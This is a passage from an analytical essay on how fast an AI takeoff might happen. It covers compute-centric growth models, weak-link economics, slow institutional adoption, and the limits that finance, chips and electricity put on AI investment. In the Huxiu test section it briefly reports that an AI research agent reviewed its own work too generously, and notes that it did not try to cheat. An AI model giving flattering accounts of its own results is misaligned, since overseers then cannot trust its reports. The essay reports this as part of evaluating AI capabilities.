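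Yudkowsky has so far been right about growth too. World output still grows at an ordinary rate, although AI is far more capable than it was in 2021. This doesn't settle the matter, because Christiano's view also implies a period before growth takes off.

By Christiano's own account, there may not be much of that time left. In Patel's November interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth, and adds that, apart from the dates, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

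The forecast is still awkward for the 2018 argument. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027, the economy would have barely begun to accelerate. World output could still double over four years before it doubled in one, because factories and power stations take time to build, but most of the economic upheaval would come after superintelligence. In that third of cases, events would look more like Yudkowsky's picture than Christiano's.

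### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 report tried to work out how long the intermediate stages would last. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. His model connects AI to the rest of the economy in a circle:

1. The capability of the best AI depends on the effective compute used to train it, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Ten times as many chips and algorithms ten times as efficient have the same effect.
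2. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks, both in the economy and in research.
3. Automation raises output and shows investors what AI is worth. They spend a growing share of a growing economy on chips, training runs and research.
4. More money and more AI researchers improve both hardware and software. Effective compute rises faster, and the circle begins again.

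The length of the takeoff then depends on how fast effective compute grows and how much more of it is needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than one that can do 20% of them. Davidson's central guess was roughly 10,000 times as much. For a takeoff of three years, effective compute would have to grow about 22-fold a year.

AI speeds up research by taking over tasks that people would otherwise have to do. Suppose research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI does its share instantly. If AI does 20% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other 80% and get 1.25 times as much done. At 50% they get twice as much done, and at 90% ten times as much. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the same pattern, in which early coding tools speed up AI research a little and nearly human-level systems that work on their own speed it up many times.

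As a simplified example, suppose that effective compute would grow tenfold a year if people did all the work, that each tenfold increase lets AI do another 20% of the tasks, and that problems don't get harder.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Time for effective compute to rise tenfold |
|---|---|
| From 20% to 40% | 8.4 months |
| From 40% to 60% | 6 months |
| From 60% to 80% | 3.6 months |
| From 80% to 100% | 1.2 months |

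The whole transition takes about 19 months, compared with four years without AI's help, and the last fifth of the progress takes five weeks. Progress accelerates without a sudden jump at any point. The calculation overstates the speed, because automation speeds up programming more than it speeds up data centre construction, and because problems get harder. Davidson's model accounts for both.

He gave these odds for the time from 20% to 100% of tasks:

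| Length of takeoff | Davidson's probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | about 10% |
| Less than 1 year | about 25% |
| Less than 3 years | about 50% |
| Less than 10 years | about 80% |

The spread of the estimates is more informative than the often-cited three-year median. The model allows a takeoff in a single season, but it also gives a probability of about 20% to one that lasts more than a decade. Much of this spread comes from uncertainty about the distance, which nobody has measured. If the distance were a factor of 100, AI could cross it very quickly. If some crucial insight were missing, the framework would not really apply, because it assumes that more effective compute reliably produces more capability.

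Several inputs are now out of date. Davidson's central guess was that training an AI to do every cognitive task would take about 10^36 operations with the algorithms of the early 2020s, which put full automation around 2040. Forethought's more recent figure, 10^29, is ten million times smaller. Better algorithms explain part of that difference, but probably not all of it. Algorithms have also improved faster than expected. Estimates available in early 2023 had algorithmic efficiency doubling every nine months or more, while Chan and colleagues put the recent figure at 4.5 months. Investment has also risen sooner than in Davidson's central scenario.

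These changes clearly bring the takeoff nearer, but their effect on its length is less clear. Faster algorithms shorten it. But part of the speed in the model comes from a surge of new investment during the takeoff, and companies that have already spent the money can't make the same increase again. The 2023 odds are best read as showing how uncertain the length is. It's also unclear whether the takeoff has already started, since nobody knows if AI has passed the 20% mark.

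### Research sectors that help one another

The 2023 model includes hardware, software and the wider economy, but one has to run it to see what it predicts. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for explosive growth, which it defines as growth faster than exponential. The paper models the economy as a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers.

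Two kinds of feedback speed up growth in their model. Sectors improve one another's research, and higher output pays for more research. Diminishing returns slow growth. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is stronger than the diminishing returns.

A feedback loop that would fade in one sector may need only a small contribution from a second to keep accelerating. Suppose that AI does all software research, and that each doubling of effort there eventually yields 0.8 doublings of software efficiency. That loop fades on its own. Suppose AI also does 5% of the research on chips, so that doubling the AI workforce raises total effort on chips by about a twentieth of a doubling. If chip research has a high return, such as five doublings of performance per dollar for each doubling of effort, this adds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 doublings. Either improvement lets the same budget run more AI researchers.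 Each doubling of the AI workforce therefore leads to 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 further doublings, and the combined loop keeps accelerating.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors 5% automated, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning a date at which the equations give infinite growth. Ord's objection about generations applies to the infinite growth, so the useful result is that growth speeds up a great deal within those six years.

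Six years is slow by the standards of a software-only explosion, which could be over in months. But 5% is a strikingly low requirement. It means that robots need not run the factories, and that most research outside software can still depend on people. (Software research has to be *fully* automated, however, and the simulation takes that as given.)

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop can sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops most likely to sustain an acceleration are also the slowest. If those odds are about right, even someone who doubts that software alone could sustain an acceleration has good reason to expect one that unfolds over years.

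Bottlenecks are the obvious objection. Suppose again that every task is necessary and that AI does 95% of them instantly. People can then concentrate on the remaining 5% and produce 20 times as much. Output then stops growing unless AI takes over some of the remaining work. Halving the human share to 2.5% doubles output, and halving it again to 1.25% doubles output once more.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. That condition could easily fail, because the last few per cent of tasks may involve physical work, legal responsibility or customers who insist on dealing with a person. The growth rate keeps rising only if each halving of the share of tasks left to humans takes less time than the one before. If every halving takes the same time, output grows exponentially, at a constant rate.

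*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article for general readers, points out that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI openly plan to use their models to develop the next ones. These plans make it reasonable to assume that software research will be automated, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly everyone else will automate.

### Explosive growth from ordinary work

Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, has argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, and only a small part from automating research. Doing all of a researcher's job takes many of the abilities that other jobs need, so he expects broad automation to be well under way before AI completely replaces researchers.

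The growth would come largely from building up capital. Today a firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets less than twice the output, and factories can't make more workers. If AI and robots could do every job, machines could make and operate more machines. Suppose a set of machines produces output worth its own cost each year and doesn't wear out, and its owners reinvest half of that output. The stock of machines then grows by 50% a year and doubles about every 20 months, even if nobody invents anything.

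Research makes growth faster still. Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu compare this effect with the distant past, when more output fed more people and more people had more ideas, so growth accelerated over the centuries. Extra output no longer produces extra people, but it could produce extra AI workers, which would restore the feedback. They define explosive growth as about ten times today's rate, or around 30% a year.

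The return to research matters less in this scenario than in a software-only explosion. Machines that can copy themselves already turn each doubling of capital into another doubling, so their feedback loop has a strength of 1 without any research. Any contribution from research raises it above 1, even if ideas are getting much harder to find. But land and minerals don't double along with the machines, and research has to make up for that before growth can accelerate.

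The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in a review of growth models. Fully automating production would raise growth dramatically in nearly all of them. Automating research would speed up the change, but might not produce it alone. (This isn't independent of the network model, since Korinek is an author of both papers.)

This route requires a great deal of physical construction and AI that can handle physical work. It also assumes that wide automation arrives early, but recent progress hasn't quite followed that order. AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, which are much closer to AI research than to most people's jobs.

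Erdil's forecasts have moved earlier. When Patel interviewed him and Besiroglu in April 2025, the opening part was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". In the November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. That is about fifteen years earlier, though the two milestones may not be identical.

He still gives the software-only route a 10–20% chance over the next three years, because he doesn't think the evidence shows that AI could improve itself many times over before the process stalled. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

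Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

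## The case that progress stays gradual

The best-known doubters accept that AI is improving quickly. AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. At Anthropic, its share was above 80% by May 2026, according to Ortiz's *Recursive R&D Atlas*. But the doubters don't think these abilities will bring a sudden takeoff. Robin Hanson argues that no single improvement is big enough to matter much. The economist Charles Jones expects the tasks AI can't do to hold back everything else. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people and organisations will take decades to put AI to full use.

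### Many small innovations

In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that technology improves because many people make small innovations and copy, buy and build on each other's work. A project that worked alone would miss everyone else's ideas, so he didn't expect one AI in one laboratory to outgrow the rest of the world.

Growth is steady when it comes from many small innovations. Suppose world output grows by 3% in a year thanks to 10,000 equally small improvements. If one of them were a hundred times as big as the others, growth would rise to about 3.03%. To cause a visible jump, a single innovation would have to be as big as thousands of ordinary ones combined.

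Hanson still holds this view. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by a supporter of Yudkowsky, quotes a later post in which Hanson says the world economy grows steadily because most innovations are tiny. He also predicts a transition at some point in the next few centuries, lasting about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. Doubling every three months would multiply output by 16 in a year. But Hanson doesn't think that one project will jump ahead and cause this growth.

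In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later. That advice is sensible if progress comes in small steps and the big changes are a long way off. Given what AI can already do, the second condition now looks doubtful, and "the next few centuries" seems a very long time to allow.

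In the 2008 debate, Hanson also thought a capable AI would need a vast store of knowledge more than a few deep insights into design, and he had hopes for Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Language models do depend on a vast store of knowledge, but they have a fairly simple design and learn nearly all of it from text. Each leading company puts that knowledge into one general-purpose model, whereas Hanson pictured many specialists trading their parts.

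People who expect a faster takeoff can also accept that every innovation is small. If AI does the innovating, 10,000 small improvements might take a month instead of a year. Growth of 3% a month comes to about 43% a year, even though no improvement is bigger than before. In the research loop, algorithmic efficiency can likewise rise through many small gains that arrive faster and faster. Hanson's argument therefore counts against a sudden jump but hardly at all against acceleration.

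It also counts against one company leaving all the others behind, and his view has held up better on this point. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that rivals, especially states, can match the leading models' abilities within months. That fits with ideas spreading quickly. It would be less reassuring if the research loop became very strong, because a lead of a few months could then be worth several years of progress at the old pace.

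### Weak links

Jones, whose 1995 equation for research appears in the first section, has a different reason to expect gradual change. Most work consists of many tasks that all have to get done, so being extremely good at some of them has limited benefit. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the other tasks weak links. He points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, for example, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

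Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017. They treated AI as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over one task after another. In their model, the remaining tasks can hold growth down no matter how many others AI has taken over. But they also found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research.

To see how weak links work, suppose a product costs $100 to make, and half of that pays for tasks that AI learns to do for free. Each unit still needs the other $50 of work, so $100 now pays for two units and output per dollar doubles. It rises no further, even if the AI becomes a million times better at its half of the work.

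Even the doubling happens only if people and machines can move to the remaining work. If accountants who lose their jobs can't become electricians, and the electricians were already busy, output doesn't rise.

The result changes if producers can use more of what AI provides and less of everything else. For example, a builder might use unlimited free design work to save on materials. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, producers use σ% more of it relative to the other. If producers must use inputs in fixed proportions, σ is 0.

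Let s be the share of costs in the tasks that become free. When σ is below 1, output for the same spending is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

This formula assumes that people and machines move to the remaining tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive a version with exponent σ/(1−σ), in which people and machines stay at their current tasks. The table gives both results for the example, where s is one half.

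| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output if people and machines stay put | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no change | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.19 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Much therefore depends on σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. At that value, making a third of the economy's work free would raise output by slightly less than a fifth if people keep doing the same work. They use a third to represent all cognitive work because it is about half of what the economy pays to labour. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a gain of 19% from a calculation in which AI replaces half of all inputs.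 That matches the second row of the table.

Computers provide some evidence that σ is below 1. If it were above 1, spending on computers would have taken up a growing share of the economy as prices fell, because people would have bought so many more of them. In his talk *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) reported that computers' share of US output rose from about 2.5% to 3.1% during the 1990s, then fell to about 2%. Still, one industry is weak evidence for a number that covers every task in the economy. Substitution also tends to get easier with time as firms redesign how they work, so low values of σ are more convincing for the next few years than for the next few decades.

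Weak links also operate within single jobs. Jones recalls Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their job involves more than reading scans.

### When AI reaches the remaining tasks

In the worked example, output is limited to twice its original level only while AI is confined to half the work. Each time the share left to people halves, that limit doubles. The long-run outcome depends on whether some tasks always stay with people.

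Suppose AI eventually does everything except tasks that make up 5% of costs, such as running a kindergarten or comforting a confused patient at night. With σ at 0.3, the formulas give about 3.6 times as much output if nobody moves into the remaining work, and about 70 times as much if everybody does. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those last tasks. If AI and robots can do those tasks too, the limit disappears and growth can become explosive. Even the pessimistic version allows a transformed economy, so the weak-link argument is mainly about timing.

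Jones sums up his work with Tonetti in his slides by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly!" They simulated the timing with a model in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. When they fitted it to the whole US private business sector since 1950, growth accelerated so slowly that it reached only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a second simulation, machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then reached about 6% a year by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040, and income became infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people.

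These dates are less reliable than the argument behind them. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year, and calculated from its answers that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation happened at half the pace ChatGPT reported, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Still, as Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the weak-link argument probably explains most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers. One reply is that history is a poor guide to how soon AI will automate the remaining tasks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation much earlier than Jones and Tonetti do, and mainly for that reason forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in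 the fastest scenario in another version of their paper.

Bayesian Investor also disputes the assumption that the economy has a fixed set of tasks. Firms sometimes find a way to do without a bottleneck instead of automating it, as when email removed the need to lick envelopes. Jones and Tonetti answer this by defining tasks broadly, so that a hand tool, an ox and a GPS-guided tractor are three ways to till the soil. That definition covers email, as another way to deliver a message, but it doesn't settle how quickly people will find ways around the remaining tasks.

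The more important reply for a takeoff is that AI doesn't have to automate the whole economy to speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that most valuable work requires, and point out that the narrow ones could accelerate on their own.

A sudden takeoff would require that no part of research stays slow. If writing code takes half of a research team's time, writing it instantly would at most double the team's output. The other half goes to work such as choosing problems, inventing methods and judging results.

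So far, AI is much better at some parts of this work than at others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). The research group Epoch AI tested whether leading models could invent a new training technique. It compared their attempts with a method by human researchers, unseen by the models, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. This is direct evidence that inventing new techniques is a weak link, although the test covers only one invention so far.

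More agents don't necessarily help. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies, reviewing one another's work and exchanging messages. They checked results reliably when they ran the code, and some publicly corrected their own mistakes, but they produced few new ideas.

Other evidence points the other way. In mathematics, AI has found proofs that the best human experts had missed, which takes more than competent execution. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The paper also mentions broader analyses claiming that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now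 exceeds that of human experts. This is hard to reconcile with the Epoch AI result, though judging a proposed experiment may be much easier than inventing a method. Choosing questions still looks like a weakness in late 2026, but nobody has shown that it will remain one for long.

### The pace of institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if AI becomes very capable. They made the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. In a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution and rejected the label of AI sceptic.

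Their framework has three stages, which Jotwell, a journal of reviews by legal scholars, illustrates with law firms. Training a better language model is an invention. Building a good legal research tool with it is an innovation. Persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Companies can speed up invention by buying more chips, but not diffusion, which requires other people to change how they work and often requires regulators to agree.

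Electricity is the standard precedent. As Jones explained in his 2025 talk, factory owners had to redesign their factories before electricity made much difference. For AI, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give clinical trials as a source of delay, much as Yudkowsky did with vaccines. They think such delays can be shortened, and argue that governments and scientists should look for faster ways to test drugs. Their new research organisation will study such bottlenecks.

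Unreliability gives organisations another reason to hesitate. *The 99th percentile illusion in AI* describes tests of 14 leading models in February 2026, with 500 trials in each configuration. Accuracy had improved a great deal between model generations, but consistency barely had. A hospital that can't predict when a system will fail has to keep someone checking it, and that person may miss errors.

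The overall economy has so far looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In May 2026 they noted that US growth was still average and unemployment was below 5%. Programming has matched their expectations much less well. Within a few years of the first useful coding tools, AI was writing most of the code at the companies that make it. Narayanan acknowledged in the keynote that AI researchers had faced the question of how to adapt before lawyers or journalists did. AI companies can adopt their own technology without persuading anyone else, so slow adoption by law firms wouldn't directly slow the research loop, though it would hold back the economy and perhaps the revenue that pays for more chips.

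Critics also object to the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, that doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole disagreement is about whether AI will eventually be able to do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. Such an AI could build the products and redesign the workflows itself, which would remove some of the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity. It would still have to wait for clinical trials and for customers to trust it.

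Narayanan said in the keynote that his and Kapoor's framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. He takes that prospect seriously, but he doesn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The remaining disagreement about a sudden takeoff in capabilities is therefore mostly about whether AI can do open-ended research, which Kapoor and colleagues have started to test directly.

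Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes a first test in which researchers took two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an AI system each paper's research question, six days and $3,000 worth of computing power. One task was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to build a fault detector for a type of neural network. The system used Claude Opus 4.8 and could search the internet, run experiments and create further agents to help. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work.

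They scored one of the system's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The system had run hundreds of experiments within days and hadn't tried to cheat, but it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when its method failed, and reviewed its own work too generously. It also left much of its time and computing power unused, so a bigger budget alone probably wouldn't have fixed these problems.

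Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be harsh when they judge someone else's answer to their question. Some experts also told the publisher of *Nature*, Huxiu's source, that a stricter scaffold would fix some of the problems. But the result is consistent with the Epoch AI test, and the failures are in judgement, which is harder to train than skills a computer can grade. Kapoor thinks full automation of open-ended research is still a long way off. His group plans to repeat the test regularly with better models, and a run of good scores would be strong evidence against that view.

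Slow adoption doesn't protect against every danger. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Jones notes that weak links delay the benefits of AI, but a single broken one can do a lot of damage, for example if someone uses AI to hack a virology laboratory or the financial system.

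## Whether investment can keep growing

Slow adoption matters most for the investment loop, because customers eventually have to pay for the chips. So far they have paid more every year, and investors have also put in a great deal of money. For the loop to help cause a takeoff, this growth has to continue until spending on AI is a large part of the world economy.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an example of this loop. Its models won over many business customers, and its revenue reached about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion on computing that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. That month it also raised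 $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

Anthropic's computing bill has been growing fourfold a year. If that continues, $81 billion would pay for slightly less than one year of computing, compared with two years if spending stayed at the third-quarter rate.

### Customers' money and investors' money

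Revenue from customers is fairly stable, since few businesses suddenly cancel a useful tool, but funding from investors depends on their expectations, which can change within hours.

The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The total leaves out Google, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its revenue. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026. Todd thought this pace couldn't last, partly because there weren't enough chips to serve that many customers.

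OpenAI's growth has since stalled. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal plan, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). In October, OpenAI reportedly expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year.

The reports attribute the flat revenue partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released that model on 17 November, so it can't explain why revenue was already flat in October. Competition from Anthropic and Google is probably a better explanation, and if customers merely switched, the loop is as strong as before across the industry. The revenue figures are also uncertain, because they come from leaks and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates an annual rate.

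OpenAI depends on investors much more than Anthropic does. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times its computing bill, though it has other costs too. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion, and Landymore puts its operating loss at $13.5 billion, so revenue covered a little over 40% of its costs of about $23.5 billion. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and another $40 billion next year. It is struggling to complete a funding round, even after cutting the target from $30 billion to $20 billion. However, a person familiar with its finances told *Fortune* that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last about three years if most of it is cash.

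The biggest buyers of chips are cloud companies, which rent out computing power or use it themselves. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports an October 2026 forecast by the market research firm TrendForce for nine of them: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce expects their combined capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, to rise by 106% in 2026 to $957 billion, and by another 60% in 2027 to more than $1.5 trillion.

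These companies can fund much of their AI spending from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping. That makes them financially sturdier than OpenAI, but they are still investing because of what they expect AI to earn. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $118 billion a year at recent rates, only an eighth of what the nine companies are spending. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because data centres last for years and a lot of AI computing never passes through those two companies, including the recommender systems and image generation that Epoch AI mentions. Even so, most of the spending is clearly based on expected rather than current revenue.

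### How much of the money buys more chips

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated this spending. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast that eight of the nine companies would spend more than $520 billion in 2026. By May 2026, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) forecast $830 billion for all nine.

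Some of the increase in investment has bought nothing extra, because components have become much more expensive. Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion, about $107 billion more than the year before. Higher component prices accounted for roughly $25 billion of that increase, or about a quarter.

Higher prices may account for a larger fraction of the spending increase across the whole group, mainly because of memory chips. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast that contract prices for the main type of server memory would rise by about 270% during 2026, and that memory and storage chips would take 47% of the cloud companies' capital expenditure, or about $450 billion. If the companies paid on average twice as much as in 2025 for the same memory, higher prices would account for $225 billion of that, which is nearly half of the $492 billion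 by which their total spending rose. A quarter to a half seems a reasonable guess for the fraction.

TrendForce expected memory's share to reach 68% in 2027 while total spending grew by half. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $53 goes to things other than memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, but only $48 of it on those other things, so memory would account for more than the entire increase.

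This forecast is hard to believe, because it implies that the nine companies would spend about $940 billion on memory. Gartner (2026), another research firm, expects the whole world, including phone makers, to spend somewhat over $1 trillion on it that year. One of the two forecasts is probably wrong, but both imply that memory will remain expensive.

Forecasts of server shipments also suggest that much of the money goes to higher prices. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow by only 32% in 2026 and 36% in 2027. It attributes part of the higher spending forecast to advance payments that suppliers use to secure scarce parts. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026) warns that companies may have brought some purchases forward, which would leave less to buy later.

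But a new server can do far more than an old one, so computing power is the better measure. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It grew about sixfold in 2023. So despite higher prices, spending still buys much more computing power every year.

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the stock of installed chips has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That can't continue unless sales speed up again, because a stock can't keep growing faster than the yearly additions to it do. Growth may already be slowing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts it at 2.6-fold over the latest year. But the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in that time because newer chips have faster memory and better connections.

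### The ceiling

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so $957 billion is 0.8% of it. The table shows how long spending would take to reach larger shares, with world output held constant.

| Share of world output | Yearly spending | If spending doubles every year | At 60% a year | At 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | 1.3 years | 2 years | 3.5 years |
| 5% | $6 trillion | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 7 years |
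| 10% | $12 trillion | 3.6 years | 5.4 years | 9.6 years |

Ordinary growth in world output would delay the dates in the first two columns by only a few months. The world now devotes about a quarter of its output to investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories. Spending 10% of output on AI would be equivalent to two-fifths of that investment. AI investment therefore can't keep growing at its recent pace beyond the early 2030s unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

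To see what financing 10% would take, suppose the equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10% a year. Each dollar invested must then earn about 26 cents a year for five years. If annual spending doubles every year until it reaches $12 trillion, the equipment from the last five years will have cost about $23 trillion and must earn about $6 trillion a year. If electricity, staff and other running costs take up half of revenue, AI must bring in about $12 trillion a year.

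That is about a fifth of what the world pays for labour, and close to the roughly $10 trillion implied by Davidson's 20% threshold for the start of a takeoff. So investors could finance spending on this scale out of AI revenue only if AI were already doing a substantial part of the world's work. Expectations of future revenue can sustain investment until a takeoff starts, but after that the money has to come from what AI actually earns.

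Revenue would have to grow about 3.6-fold a year to get from $118 billion to $12 trillion in time. If spending grows by 60% a year instead, revenue would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year. Both growth figures are somewhat too high, because the $118 billion leaves out the AI revenue of every other company. The leading companies' revenue grew more than 2.5-fold in both 2024 and 2025, so that rate isn't absurd. But they would have to sustain it for about five more years, starting from what is already one of the larger industries in the world.

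For now, a lack of demand for AI doesn't seem to be limiting investment. In spring 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing only 3.4-fold. The price of renting an AI chip normally falls by about 30% a year as better ones appear, but Todd found that it had risen by 30% in four months. This suggests that people want to use the chips and that companies haven't built far too many.

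This is only weak evidence about revenue several years from now. The token estimates are very uncertain, and because token prices fall, ten times as many tokens bring in less than ten times as much money. Some of the demand also comes from AI companies spending investors' money.

### Power, factories and politics

The supply of chips limits how much computing power investors can buy. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and that customers were still asking for more. That $56 billion is about 6% of what the nine cloud companies are spending. TSMC has good reason to be careful, since a new factory has to stay busy for many years and TSMC would be left with it if its customers' plans fell through.

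Memory makers face the same choice. TrendForce expects new factories and better processes to raise the supply of memory for servers by 27% in 2027, far less than the 2.5-fold growth in computing power. AI companies can partly get around this by designing systems with less memory, but models need memory to work through long documents and long tasks.

Electricity may become a bigger limit. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while its electrical capacity tripled, so efficiency improved by about a third a year. If the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year with the same improvement in efficiency, its electricity needs will roughly double every year. They would reach 240 gigawatts by the end of 2028,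 about half of what the United States now uses on average.

This extrapolation is crude, but it puts the electricity problem at about the same time as the financial one. Companies can build their own gas turbines or move to places with spare power, but they can't add half of America's electricity supply in two years by any method that exists today.

Politics also matters because AI computing power is concentrated in one country. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. Local governments there can refuse planning permission for a data centre, and utilities can refuse or delay a grid connection. A company that has to cancel a site can usually build elsewhere, but it loses a year or two, and its chips lose value while they sit unused. A few cancelled projects would hardly affect the total, but national restrictions on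 data centres or their power use could slow the whole loop, because no other country has the capacity to take over quickly.

### What slower growth in computing power would do

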